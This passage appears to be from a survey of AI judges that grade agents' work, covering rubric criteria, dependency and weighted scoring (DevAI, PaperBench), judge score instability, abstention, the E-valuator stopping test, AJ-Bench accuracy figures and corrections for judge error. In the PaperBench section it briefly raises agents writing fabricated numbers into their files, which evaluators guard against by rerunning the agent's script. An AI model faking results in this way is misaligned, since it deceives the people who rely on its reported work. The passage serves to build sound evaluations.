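Reviewers can find overly narrow criteria by grading a solution they know is good, preferably one that takes an unusual approach. If developers' accepted fixes lose points, as they did in Agentic Rubrics, reviewers should recheck the criteria. To find missing requirements, they can look for a bad answer that passes. *RubricArmor* (2026) partly automates this by giving a model an answer that exposes a defect in the rubric and asking it to revise the criteria. It tells the model to allow other correct solutions and add no requirements that the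 task doesn't support, but a person should still check that the model has followed these instructions.

No rubric can list every way a task might go wrong. For example, an agent may buy the right product but add a warranty that nobody wanted. Rosset and colleagues therefore search the trajectory separately for unrequested actions with real consequences, and people have to decide which of these actions matter.

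Models can do much of the remaining work. Rosset and colleagues had a research agent design a judge from high-level principles. The agent's design was about 70% as good as an expert's and took 5% of the time. The agent made mostly small, cautious edits and missed the larger changes that had helped the expert most, but it improved the expert's finished version when it started from that.

A little human input can make a judge much more accurate. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Flash was right 58.0% of the time with a full rubric it wrote itself, and 75.4% of the time with just two criteria from the human-written rubric.

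## From yes-or-no verdicts to graded scores

Even when a rubric has the right requirements, most agent judges answer only yes or no on each one. Suppose `sales.xlsx` must contain all 12,000 records. One agent leaves the file empty, and another loses 10 records. Both get "unsatisfied", although the second file is almost right.

### What a yes or no leaves out

A yes-or-no requirement has only one boundary to define, between enough and not enough, while a five-point scale has four, and judges can disagree about each. Binary verdicts are also easy to compare with reference labels. Zhuge and colleagues made DevAI's requirements binary to avoid ambiguity.

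This choice can affect which tasks a benchmark includes. Shi and colleagues label work as a success or a failure. For office software, they kept only tasks whose completion produces a concrete change on the screen. They excluded tasks with subjective elements, so their benchmark doesn't measure how well judges assess qualities such as the design of a slide.

Binary verdicts don't distinguish near misses, like the file with 11,990 records, from complete failures. They also don't show how serious an error is, since a missing column heading and a column of wrong amounts each count as one failure. Work that barely meets a requirement gets the same verdict as excellent work, and a judge that is almost certain gives the same answer as one that is guessing.

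Finer requirements recover some of this. A rubric could ask whether the file has at least 11,900 records and, separately, whether it has all 12,000. The judge still answers yes or no to each question, but a near miss now earns partial credit. How much credit depends on how the rubric combines the answers.

### Dependency scoring in DevAI

The simplest score is the share of requirements that the work meets. DevAI also has a stricter version that counts a requirement only if the work meets everything it depends on. Let $v_i$ be 1 if the judge accepts requirement $i$ on its own and 0 if not. The dependency verdict is

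$$d_i = v_i \prod_{j \in \text{pre}(i)} d_j$$

where $\text{pre}(i)$ is the set of requirements that $i$ depends on. The score is the average of the $d_i$.

In task 51, the hidden-text task, R2 (the word "FUTURE") depends on R1 (1080p images), and R1 on R0 (the script). A single failure costs more the earlier it comes:

| Only failure | Independent score | Dependency score |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2/3 | 0 |
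| R1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| R2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Neither method is always fair. If an agent ignores the blog post but makes the right images another way, the user has most of what they wanted, yet the dependency score is 0. Independent scoring can give credit for work that is useless without the missing part. It can also force graders to imagine that part, as when one of DevAI's human evaluators judged later requirements as if a minimal working version of the failed one existed.

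Taking dependencies between requirements into account lowered GPT-Pilot's human-graded score from 44.80% to 28.96%. About 58 of the roughly 164 requirements it met therefore depended, directly or indirectly, on one it had failed. OpenHands also lost about a third of its score, and MetaGPT lost 70%. The ranking of the three agents stayed the same, but GPT-Pilot's lead over OpenHands shrank from 1.9 percentage points to 0.3.

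A judge's mistakes can spread in the same way. Suppose an agent meets all three requirements in a chain, and the judge has an independent 90% chance of recognizing each one. The expected independent score is 0.90, but the expected dependency score is (0.90 + 0.81 + 0.73) / 3 ≈ 0.81. In the DevAI experiment, the agent judge without trajectories overrated GPT-Pilot by 8.2 points on independent scoring and by 10.9 with dependencies. But on MetaGPT's work, adding dependencies shrank the gap between the judge's total and the human total from 3.3 points to 0.8.

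### PaperBench and its weighted trees

DevAI counts every requirement equally. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses weights to grade agents that try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from ICML 2024. An agent gets the paper and some clarifications from the paper's authors, and must write all the code without looking at the authors' own. It must also supply a script, `reproduce.sh`, that runs the experiments. After the agent stops, the evaluators run this script on a fresh machine, which helps them distinguish real results from numbers that the agent wrote into its files.

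The agent never sees the rubric, which is a tree. At the top is a general statement, such as "The core contributions of the paper have been reproduced." Below it are branches for the individual contributions, which divide further until an expert could check each final item, or leaf, in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total, from 69 in the smallest to 1,963 in the largest. There are three kinds of leaf:

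- Code development: the source code appears to implement something correctly.
- Execution: running the script carried out a particular step.
- Result match: the output supports a particular finding in the paper.

Result-match leaves alone would be enough to define a replication. The other leaves give partial credit to an agent that wrote good code but fell short of the final numbers, because it would otherwise get nothing.

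Each leaf scores 1 or 0. Every other node scores the weighted average of its children, using the same formula that Agentic Rubrics applies to a single checklist. The top node's score is the final score. A node's weight reflects its importance relative to its siblings, not how hard it is to achieve. A leaf's contribution to the final score is limited to its share of the weight among its siblings, multiplied by the corresponding share for each node above it.

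The rubric tree doesn't specify which requirements depend on which others, though later siblings generally build on earlier ones. Starace and colleagues suggest dependency graphs as a future improvement.

### How PaperBench's judge works and how the team tested it

The judge grades each leaf separately. It gets the paper, the clarifications, the relevant files, and the requirement along with some of the requirements before it. If the files don't fit in its context window, it ranks them by relevance and reads the top ten. For a result-match leaf, it gets the script's output instead of the source code. It describes what a correct submission should contain, compares this with the files, and decides whether the requirement is met. The judge doesn't run anything, but it can use the log and output from the run on the fresh machine.

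To test it, the team graded partial replications of five papers by hand, leaf by leaf, and compared several models with these labels.

| Judge's model | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as the judge. Having an expert grade instead would cost about $1,200 per paper, assuming 12 hours of work at $100 an hour. The judge was best at result matches, with an F1 of 0.94, and worst at code development, with 0.72. The lower score makes sense because the judge has to decide whether code is correct by reading it, and Starace and colleagues consider it infeasible to determine this fully without running the code.

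The final score can easily mislead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main experiment, scored 21.0% overall, but this came mostly from code development, where it scored 35.4%. It scored only 1.8% on execution and 0.7% on result matches, so the total doesn't mean that it reproduced a fifth of the findings. Much stronger agents exist now, but a single total can hide the same kind of imbalance.

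### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose two agents convert `sales.csv`, and a judge grades their spreadsheets with this small tree:

| Branch or requirement | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Data: every record is present | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Data: column totals match the original | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Presentation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Presentation: columns have clear headings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
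| Presentation: dates share one format | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Agent A scores (4 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 0.80 and agent B scores (4 × 2/3 + 1 × 1) / 5 ≈ 0.73. If the two branches had equal weights, the same verdicts would give A 0.50 and B 0.83, reversing the ranking.

If the data branch has a share $d$ of the weight, A scores $d$ and B scores $\tfrac{2}{3}d + (1 - d) = 1 - \tfrac{d}{3}$. A scores higher only if $d$ is more than 3/4. Someone who gave the data most of the weight, say 70%, would still rank the spreadsheet with the wrong amounts first.

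A worse answer can score higher even when all criteria have equal weight. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which an answer that gets the capital of France wrong scores higher than one that correctly names Paris, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. Overlapping criteria can also reward one feature several times. In another example, an answer gets credit three times for the same recommendation and scores higher than a more informative one.

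*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes two checks on weights. The first checks whether the weights rank the criteria in the same order as a panel of experts. The second finds the highest score that work can get if it fails one essential criterion and meets all the others. If both data requirements in the tree above are essential, that score is 73%, which is what B received. Evaluators who find this too high can make an essential requirement a condition for any credit, like the critical nodes in *Mind2Web 2*.

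Weights in larger rubrics can differ greatly. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) grades financial spreadsheets on 129 criteria, and the accuracy of the final calculation counts about 130 times as much as the file extension (10.36% versus 0.08%). When a criterion doesn't apply to a task, its weight goes to the others in its category, so the category counts the same in every task.

Rankings can also stay the same when the weights change. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) tried four alternatives to its equal split between factual checks and ratings of reasoning. Average scores moved by less than 1.5 points, and the three agents kept the same order. This test takes little work, since evaluators only need to recalculate the scores from the existing verdicts.

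### Asking the judge for a number

A judge could skip the tree and give a score directly, which takes fewer decisions. Starace and colleagues compromised by keeping the top of the tree and having the judge score everything below a certain depth as one item, from 0 to 1. This cut the cost of grading to a tenth. On one submission the total score stayed close to the full tree's, but the team found the results unsatisfactory in some cases.

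The choice of scale can affect the scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5 mini grade the same answers by the same criteria on 13 numerical scales. They converted the scores to a 0–100 range and compared them with those from a 0–5 scale. Across the other scales, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Some of the scales were strange, such as 0.74 to 1.48, but even on an ordinary 0–100 scale, about 11% of scores differed by more than 10 points. Scores were more sensitive to the scale on tasks that call for judgment, such as writing, than on tasks with a checkable answer (19.9% against 11.8%).

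Some of this variation may not be due to the scale. On one set of questions, the 0.74–1.48 scale moved 28.8% of scores by more than 10 points in one of the paper's experiments but only 13.8% in another.

A judge can give the same output different scores when it grades it more than once. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge graded eight versions of each of 39 tables, or 312 outputs, three times each. It gave the same score all three times in 68.6% of cases. The gap between the highest and lowest score averaged only 2.6 points, though the largest was 25. Small gaps matter when the scores decide which version to keep, and the judge ranked the same version or versions highest in all three rounds for only 16 tables.

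Replacing numbers with categories doesn't remove this instability. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison with the same settings. The overall score moved by about one point, but 21.2% of individual outcomes changed between win, tie and loss. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needs 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs. It also warns that forcing a judge to pick a winner can exaggerate small differences in quality.

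Averages over many cases are more reliable, but they can still be too imprecise to rank similar models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found that repeated scoring could separate strong models from weak ones. But the uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between neighbors in the ranking, so *MÖVE* recommends reading the results as broad tiers.

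The judges in these experiments graded from the prompt alone, but an agent judge can often measure a quantity instead of estimating a grade. If it counts 11,990 records, the file is 99.9% complete whatever the grading scale, and anyone can repeat the count. It can't measure qualities like clarity this way.

### "Insufficient evidence" and referral to a person

A judge should be able to report that it can't settle a requirement. Shi and colleagues list deciding what counts as sufficient evidence among the basic challenges for agent judges. Evaluators also have to decide how undecided requirements affect the score. Suppose a judge finds 6 of 10 requirements satisfied and 2 unsatisfied, and can't decide the other 2. Counting the undecided ones as failures gives 60%, and leaving them out gives 75%. If the other eight verdicts are right, the true figure is between 60% and 80%, and reporting that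 range is more honest than choosing one number.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a judge that first grades a factual answer from memory. If it isn't confident enough, it searches the web and grades the answer again. If it is still unsure, it abstains and flags the case for a person to review.

The method sets the two confidence thresholds on a sample of cases with known labels, so that the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives stays below a limit chosen by the user. The error rate in the sample may be low by chance. If 10 of 100 accepted verdicts are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 16%, the upper bound at 95% confidence. The method therefore keeps this upper bound below the user's limit, and picks the thresholds that let the judge answer as many cases as possible. With a limit of 20%, one judge could answer about 45% of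 the questions in a trivia set without searching.

The guarantee requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the labeled ones. It also applies to thresholds fixed in advance, but the method tries many pairs of thresholds and picks the best, which weakens the guarantee. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a stricter version that corrects for this search. Neither version limits how often the judge abstains, and the team didn't implement the human review. The reviewers would get the hardest cases, so even a small share of referrals could take a lot of their time.

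### E-valuator: deciding when to stop a run

A judge can also score an agent's work in progress, for example by estimating after each step how likely the agent is to succeed. Stopping hopeless runs early saves money, but the judge will sometimes stop one that would have succeeded. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) call this kind of false fail a false alarm, and in *E-valuator* they turn the running scores into a statistical test that controls how often it happens.

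Stopping a run when its estimated chance of success falls below 1% doesn't keep the false alarm rate below 1%, even if the estimates are accurate. In the paper's toy example, converted to counts, 99,000 of 100,000 runs have a 0.5% chance of success and 1,000 have a 50% chance. About 495 runs in the larger group and 500 in the smaller one succeed. The 1% cutoff stops the whole larger group, including about 495 of the 995 successful runs, so the false alarm rate is about 50%.

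Repeated checks add to the problem. If each of ten checks had an independent 5% chance of stopping a good run, 40% of good runs would be stopped at some point. E-valuator takes this into account in four steps:

1. Collect finished runs, with the judge's score after each step and a label for whether the final answer was correct. Divide them into two groups.
2. Use one group to train a simple classifier for each step. From the scores so far, it estimates the probability $g_t$ that the run will succeed. If $\pi$ is the share of all runs that succeed, then

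$$M_t = \frac{1 - g_t}{g_t} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}$$

 estimates how many times as likely these scores are in a failing run as in a successful one. If 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives this one a 20% chance, $M_t$ = 4 × 1.5 = 6.

3. In the other group, take only the successful runs and record the highest $M_t$ that each one reached. Use these peaks to set a threshold that few successful runs should ever cross.
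4. Stop a new run as soon as its $M_t$ crosses the threshold.

Because the threshold is based on each run's peak, it covers all the checks in a run, however many there are. The guarantee is

$$\Pr(\text{false alarm rate} \le \alpha) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The user chooses $\alpha$ and $\delta$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, there is at least a 95% chance that the threshold will stop no more than 10% of successful runs. The remaining 5% allows for an unlucky sample in the third step. That sample needs at least $\log\delta / \log(1-\alpha)$ successful runs, which is 29 here. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.01 raises the minimum to 299. With fewer successful runs, the method is useless because it meets the guarantee only by never stopping a run.

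The guarantee holds even if the judge is inaccurate, though a poor judge catches fewer bad runs. But the successful runs in the sample must be independent and come from the same distribution as future ones, and their labels must be right. An update to the agent, a new prompt for the judge or a different mix of tasks could break this assumption. The limit on false alarms is an average over all successful runs, so they could still be common on one type of task. It doesn't cover failing runs that the test misses, but a user can swap the roles of successful and failing runs to limit those misses instead.

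The table shows results on HotpotQA, the set of multi-source questions, with $\alpha$ and $\delta$ chosen to keep false alarms to 40% overall.

| | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the judge's score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Steps 3 and 4 applied to the judge's scores | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Sadhuka and colleagues' E-valuator stayed within the limit and caught more than twice as many failing runs as the other method that did. Still, few users would accept losing 31% of their good runs. On a set of math problems, stopping runs early reduced token use by 16% but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. The judges in these experiments only read the agent's steps. E-valuator would also work with scores from an agent judge, but running checks after every step could use more compute than stopping early saves.

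### When a grade is worth having

A yes or no is enough when the result will be used to make a decision, such as whether to deliver a spreadsheet, merge a patch or add a run to the training data. It is safer here to require that every essential condition be met than to average across conditions, and safer to send undecided cases to a person. Developers who want to fix the work don't need a grade either, since the individual verdicts and their evidence are more useful to them.

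Evaluators usually don't need graded scores to compare agents on easier tasks. The share of tasks each agent completes is simple to understand, and evaluators who know the judge's error rates can correct this share for them. On very hard tasks, the share is not very informative because agents complete few or none of them. GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each completed one of DevAI's 55 tasks, and no agent in the PaperBench study fully replicated a paper. Detecting progress on such tasks requires partial credit, preferably with separate scores for different kinds of requirement.

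Grades are also useful for choosing among several imperfect attempts and for judging qualities with no natural pass mark, such as clear writing. In both cases, the judge should score the work more than once, and evaluators should treat small differences in score as ties.

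## How accurate agent judges are

The first agent judge agreed with people on 84% to 92% of DevAI's requirements, but DevAI contains only small AI projects. Researchers have since tested agent judges on web research, databases, office documents and financial work, and the results vary much more.

### AJ-Bench

The broadest of these tests is AJ-Bench, which Shi and colleagues published in April 2026. It has 155 tasks and 516 trajectories, each labeled for success or failure, in three domains. In the search domain, agents answered questions that needed either several linked searches ("deep") or a large table of facts ("wide"). In the data systems domain, they reorganized files or changed records in Postgres, a database program. In the office domain, they edited PowerPoint, Word and Excel documents on screen.

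For data and office tasks, the team replays the recorded actions so that an agent judge can open the files, query the database or operate the program. For search tasks, the agent judge browses the web. A text-only judge gets the same trajectory but no tools.

People checked most of the labels. But the labels for wide search come from a majority vote of six language models, so a judge's score there partly measures how often it agrees with other models.

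The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over three runs.

| | GPT-5-mini, text only | GPT-5-mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, text only | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools | Gemini 3 Pro, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 60.84 | 65.93 | 63.65 | 72.47 | 72.70 |
| Deep search | 68.42 | 75.69 | 62.91 | 82.14 | 81.26 |
| Files | 60.41 | 67.54 | 60.31 | 72.60 | 75.69 |
| Postgres | 65.52 | 67.30 | 66.31 | 72.70 | 73.20 |
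| PowerPoint | 45.05 | 76.28 | 58.38 | 83.14 | 76.10 |
| Word | 48.41 | 72.22 | 69.77 | 78.64 | 72.14 |
| Excel | 64.36 | 81.89 | 70.12 | 79.71 | 74.28 |
| Average | 59.00 | 72.41 | 64.49 | 77.34 | 75.05 |

Tools raised both models' averages by about 13 points. GPT-5-mini gained between 18 and 31 points on office software but only 1.78 on Postgres. One likely reason is that a record of clicks shows little of the finished document, while a record of database work often includes the database's responses.

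The table doesn't support Shi and colleagues' claim that their agent judges consistently beat the best text-only judges. Gemini 3 Pro without tools scored higher than GPT-5-mini with tools. It also beat DeepSeek with tools on wide search, files and Postgres. DeepSeek's average was higher than Gemini's only because of the office tasks, which make up three-sevenths of the average but only 104 of the 516 trajectories.

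Tools did not always help, either. In a smaller test with more models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 69.76 to 62.72 on file tasks when it got tools. GPT-5-mini fell from 60.84 to 51.13 on wide search under ReAct, a different agent framework that makes the model write out its reasoning before each action.

### Turns, reasoning and screenshots

Giving DeepSeek more turns with its tools improved its scores in every domain tested. The gains were largest when the turn limit started low, and Word and PowerPoint tasks benefited most from the extra turns.

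Increasing the amount of reasoning had less effect. GPT-5-mini's average rose from 72.41 at the low setting to 75.99 at medium, then fell to 73.83 at high. DeepSeek scored 77.34 without its thinking mode and 77.11 with it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

For office tasks, the team also varied what the judge could see. Screenshots alone worked best for Word, and screenshots combined with the accessibility tree (a structured description of the screen) worked best for Excel. For PowerPoint, adding screenshots to the tree made little difference. Each program had only 24 to 42 trajectories, so a few different verdicts could change this pattern.

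DeepSeek usually called suitable tools even when it judged wrongly. In every part of the benchmark, roughly four-fifths or more of its errors came from misreading a tool's output or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. In one task, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge found every pair and noticed that the instructions covered both copies, yet it accepted the work because it considered the agent's reading "defensible".

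### The score of a judge that passes everything

Because F1 ignores correct rejections, it favors lenient judges. If a share $s$ of the cases are passes, a judge that always answers "pass" has a precision of $s$ and a recall of 1, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2s}{1 + s}$$

For $s = 0.5$, this is 66.7 on the 0–100 scale. The shares in AJ-Bench follow from the error rates that Shi and colleagues report. Let $P$ be a judge's precision, $R$ its recall and $F$ the share of failed cases that it passes. Out of all cases, $sR$ are correct passes and $(1-s)F$ are false passes, so

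$$P = \frac{sR}{sR + (1-s)F} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{PF}{R(1-P)}$$

The next table gives these shares, along with the F1 of a judge that passes everything. The last two columns show balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good work a judge passes and the share of bad work it fails. A judge that gives every case the same verdict scores 50% on this measure.

| | Cases that pass | F1 of always "pass" | GPT-5-mini, text only → tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, text only → tools |
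|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 47% | 64.1 | 61.7% → 70.6% | 62.8% → 71.0% |
| Deep search | 66% | 79.6 | 61.6% → 67.7% | 65.1% → 73.3% |
| Files | 45% | 62.0 | 61.6% → 68.3% | 59.9% → 71.0% |
| Postgres | 47% | 63.9 | 63.9% → 68.2% | 59.4% → 68.5% |
| PowerPoint | 50% | 66.7 | 59.5% → 77.8% | 67.5% → 84.1% |
| Word | 50% | 66.7 | 52.8% → 72.2% | 68.1% → 77.8% |
| Excel | 50% | 66.7 | 64.0% → 83.3% | 69.3% → 79.8% |
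| Average | | 67.1 | 60.7% → 72.6% | 64.6% → 75.1% |

(For DeepSeek on Postgres, the published recall contradicts the published rate of false fails. The table uses the latter, which reproduces the F1 score.)

A judge that always answered "pass" would average 67.1, beating nine of the 13 text-only judges in the study. GPT-5-mini with tools scores only 5 points above this baseline on average, and 4 points below it on deep search.

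Tools still improved balanced accuracy for both models in all seven parts of the benchmark, by 10 to 12 points on average. On Postgres, GPT-5-mini's F1 barely changed, but its balanced accuracy rose by 4 points because it rejected more of the failed work.

But a judge with a balanced accuracy of about 75% still makes many errors, and DeepSeek's errors were often false passes. With tools, it accepted 49% of the failed file tasks and 57% of the failed Postgres tasks.

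### Results on other kinds of work

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges on 2,464 requirements from 24 investment-banking tasks, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Two bankers graded every requirement, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. The study also used 396 requirements from personal-productivity tasks, such as sending messages and scheduling events.

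| Share of verdicts that were wrong | Banking | Productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf: an agent that chooses its own checks in the original environment | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Archipelago: a fixed procedure that extracts the contents of changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| AutoRubric: a text-only judge that reads the trajectory | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| The first agent judge, from the DevAI study | 18.5% | 19.8% |
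| Always the more common answer | 33.7% | 40.4% |

Gandalf's error rate in banking isn't far above the 7.9% of requirements on which the two bankers disagreed. But the text-only judge came close to Gandalf and made far fewer errors than the first agent judge, so being able to open files doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. The first agent judge follows a mostly fixed procedure designed for coding projects, which may explain its poor results here. Dücker and colleagues developed Gandalf themselves and haven't released the productivity data, so nobody else can check that half of the comparison.

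The team avoided the problem with F1 by calculating it for unmet requirements. A judge that passes everything then scores 0, but one that rejects everything scores 0.504 in banking and 0.747 in productivity, so a useful judge has to score higher than that. Gandalf scored 0.864 in banking and 0.955 in productivity. The first agent judge, running on GPT-5.4-Mini, scored 0.747 in productivity, the same as rejecting everything.

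Text-only judging cost $1.43 for all 24 productivity tasks, compared with $7.68 for Gandalf. In banking it cost more than Gandalf's $9.81, because AutoRubric resends the whole trajectory for every requirement. With GPT-5.4, grading a single banking task this way cost $189.

Access to the agent's files helped very little in *SkillTV-Bench*, where Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 203 trajectories of agents with written instructions, or "skills", for their tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a balanced accuracy of 56.0% when judging from text alone and 56.8% with tools and the agent's files. Only 47 trajectories were successes, and even with tools, the judge accepted about two-thirds of the failures. A guide to planning inspections, which the team refined on other tasks using the judge's past mistakes, raised balanced accuracy to 63.4%. The test is unusually hard because the team kept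 only tasks that agents sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the kind of access it has. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a judge that could request more screenshots agreed with people on 95 of 120 computer tasks, while prepared scripts that read the applications' final state agreed with them on 113. For example, the screenshots showed only part of a terminal's contents, so the judge had to guess the rest.

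Judges can also help choose among several attempts. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same model as a text-only judge and as an agent judge that ran checks, each picking the best of five attempts at command-line tasks. In the 36 tasks where some attempts passed the benchmark's tests and others failed, the text-only judge picked a passing attempt 24 times and the agent judge 30 times. However, the experiment counts a tie for first place as a success if any of the tied attempts passed. This probably favors the agent judge, which sorts attempts into five broad verdicts and so produces more ties than a judge with fine-grained scores.

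Some of an agent judge's apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. In one of these tasks, a program for finding a matrix's largest eigenvalue passed all the benchmark's tests. The judge tried 4,083 inputs and found a matrix for which the program broke the condition stated in the task. The judge's rejection was reasonable, but it counts as a false fail.

### Benchmarks of fixed answer pairs

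In most benchmarks for judges, the judge picks the better of two finished answers to the same question and has no workspace to inspect. In their survey, You and colleagues compared judges on three of these benchmarks, using published scores where possible and running the missing tests themselves. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs covering conversation, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench has 1,237 pairs with subtle errors and varied writing styles, and JudgeBench has 620 pairs with objectively right and wrong answers. The table gives each judge's accuracy. Guessing would score 50%.

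| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic* | | | |
| TIR-Judge | 89.1% | 83.7% | 66.7% |
| Agentic Reward Model | 87.6% | 64.9% | 51.9% |
| Multi-Agent Verification | 82.9% | 66.9% | 44.8% |
| VerifiAgent | 68.9% | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Themis | 52.0% | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| *Text only* | | | |
| RRM | 82.2% | 70.4% | 67.0% |
| RM-R1 | 80.1% | 72.4% | 67.7% |
| Think-RM | 86.0% | 73.9% | 64.6% |

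You et al. found that agentic methods do not consistently outperform text-only judges. TIR-Judge, which runs code, scores highest on two benchmarks, but the other four agentic methods score lower than all three text-only judges on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of checking. The text-only judges are models trained to reason about which answer is better, while Multi-Agent Verification and VerifiAgent use a Qwen3 model without this training. The strongest agentic method, TIR-Judge, was also trained for judging. The differences may therefore reflect training as much as access to evidence. AJ-Bench gives a cleaner comparison because it tests the same model with and without tools.

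Fixed pairs may also give a judge little reason to gather evidence. Everything it has to assess is in the prompt, so no answer can fail because a file is empty or a button doesn't work. The judge can often pick the better answer by comparing the two or solving the problem itself. Running code may help with a calculation, and a search may help with an unfamiliar fact, but neither helps much to decide which of two replies is more tactful. A low score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about how well a judge would inspect a workspace.

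### What counts as success

A judge's accuracy also depends on the question it has to answer. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) had model judges grade recordings of two web agents, one running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other on Qwen2.5-VL, on the same 300 tasks. The judges saw the goal, the trajectory and the final screenshot, but could not visit the websites. They decided under one rule whether the agent had probably succeeded, and under the other whether the record supported the claim that it had.

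With a judge called Astra, the change of rule removed most of Claude's lead:

| | Claude | Qwen | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably succeeded | 26.67% | 18.33% | 8.33 points |
| Record supports success | 14.50% | 13.17% | 1.33 points |

Claude still ranked first, but the second row gives a developer little reason to switch agents. When Astra could also answer "unresolved", it did so for 23.2% of Claude's runs and 12.7% of Qwen's. The stricter rule counted unclear runs as failures, and Claude had more of them.

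The lead shrank less in the other four combinations of judge and screenshots, by 1.2 to 3.7 points. In two of them, the change could have been due to chance.

More evidence can widen or narrow the gap between agents' scores. In one task, an agent had to choose the product in the second row and second column of a page. Claude chose correctly and Qwen clicked in the wrong row, but the record didn't show where the products had been. Both rules therefore scored the agents as equal until the researchers added the page layout. In another task, Astra judged that Qwen had bought the wrong laptop because the confirmation used a different name for it. Adding the original product page, which linked the two names, removed Claude's apparent lead.

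Even the reference labels give different sizes for the lead. Claude was ahead by 10.67 points according to human experts and by 0.67 according to the benchmarks' automatic checks. Evaluators need to choose which labels to use before they can say whether a judge measured the difference correctly.

### Correcting a measured success rate

Once evaluators have chosen a definition, they can estimate how much a judge's errors distort an agent's score. In AJ-Bench, 47% of the Postgres trajectories succeeded, but DeepSeek with tools, acting as the judge, passed about 74% of all the Postgres trajectories.

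The correction needs two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of good work that it passes, which is the same as recall. Specificity is the share of bad work that it fails. Then

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). If the true rate is $\theta$, the judge correctly passes a fraction $\theta \times \text{sensitivity}$ of cases and mistakenly passes a fraction $(1-\theta) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$. Setting the sum of these fractions equal to the observed rate and solving for $\theta$ gives the formula.

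Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 40% of an agent's work. The estimated true rate is

$$\frac{0.40 + 0.80 - 1}{0.90 + 0.80 - 1} = \frac{0.20}{0.70} \approx 28.6\%$$

Of the 40 percentage points, about 25.7 come from good work and 14.3 from bad work. This judge overstates the success rate when the true rate is below two-thirds and understates it when the true rate is higher.

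Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from cases that people have labeled. With 100 good and 100 bad labeled cases, the 28.6% in the example would have a margin of error of about 8 points, no matter how much work the judge graded. The labeled cases don't need the same mix of good and bad work as the cases to be scored, but the judge's two error rates must be the same in both sets.

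*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction in a study of peer review. A model judged whether two reviewers had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At these values, the correction hardly changes an observed rate of 20% but lowers a rate of 5% to about 2%. The study's main conclusions stayed the same after correction.

Evaluators could instead use their human labels to measure the success rate directly. Lee and colleagues worked out which method is more precise for the same number of labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before correcting its grades can give the more precise estimate, even if it grades an unlimited number of cases. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbots was accurate enough, though one judge was accurate enough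 on another benchmark. The agent judges in AJ-Bench, with balanced accuracies of 73% and 75%, probably wouldn't be accurate enough either.

### When the correction fails

The formula is useless if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the denominator is then 0 and the judge passes good and bad work equally often. When the sum is close to 1, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the estimate. For Han and colleagues' agent judge without the guide, the denominator is about 0.14, so an error of 1 percentage point in the observed rate shifts the estimate by about 7 percentage points.

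An observed fault rate of zero is also a problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that looked for faults in a commercial agent's conversations and reported none in one batch. The judge was known to miss most faults, so the true rate could have been anywhere from zero to a serious level, and only human review could settle which. The paper also warns against mixing units, such as using error rates measured on single requirements to correct a success rate for whole tasks.

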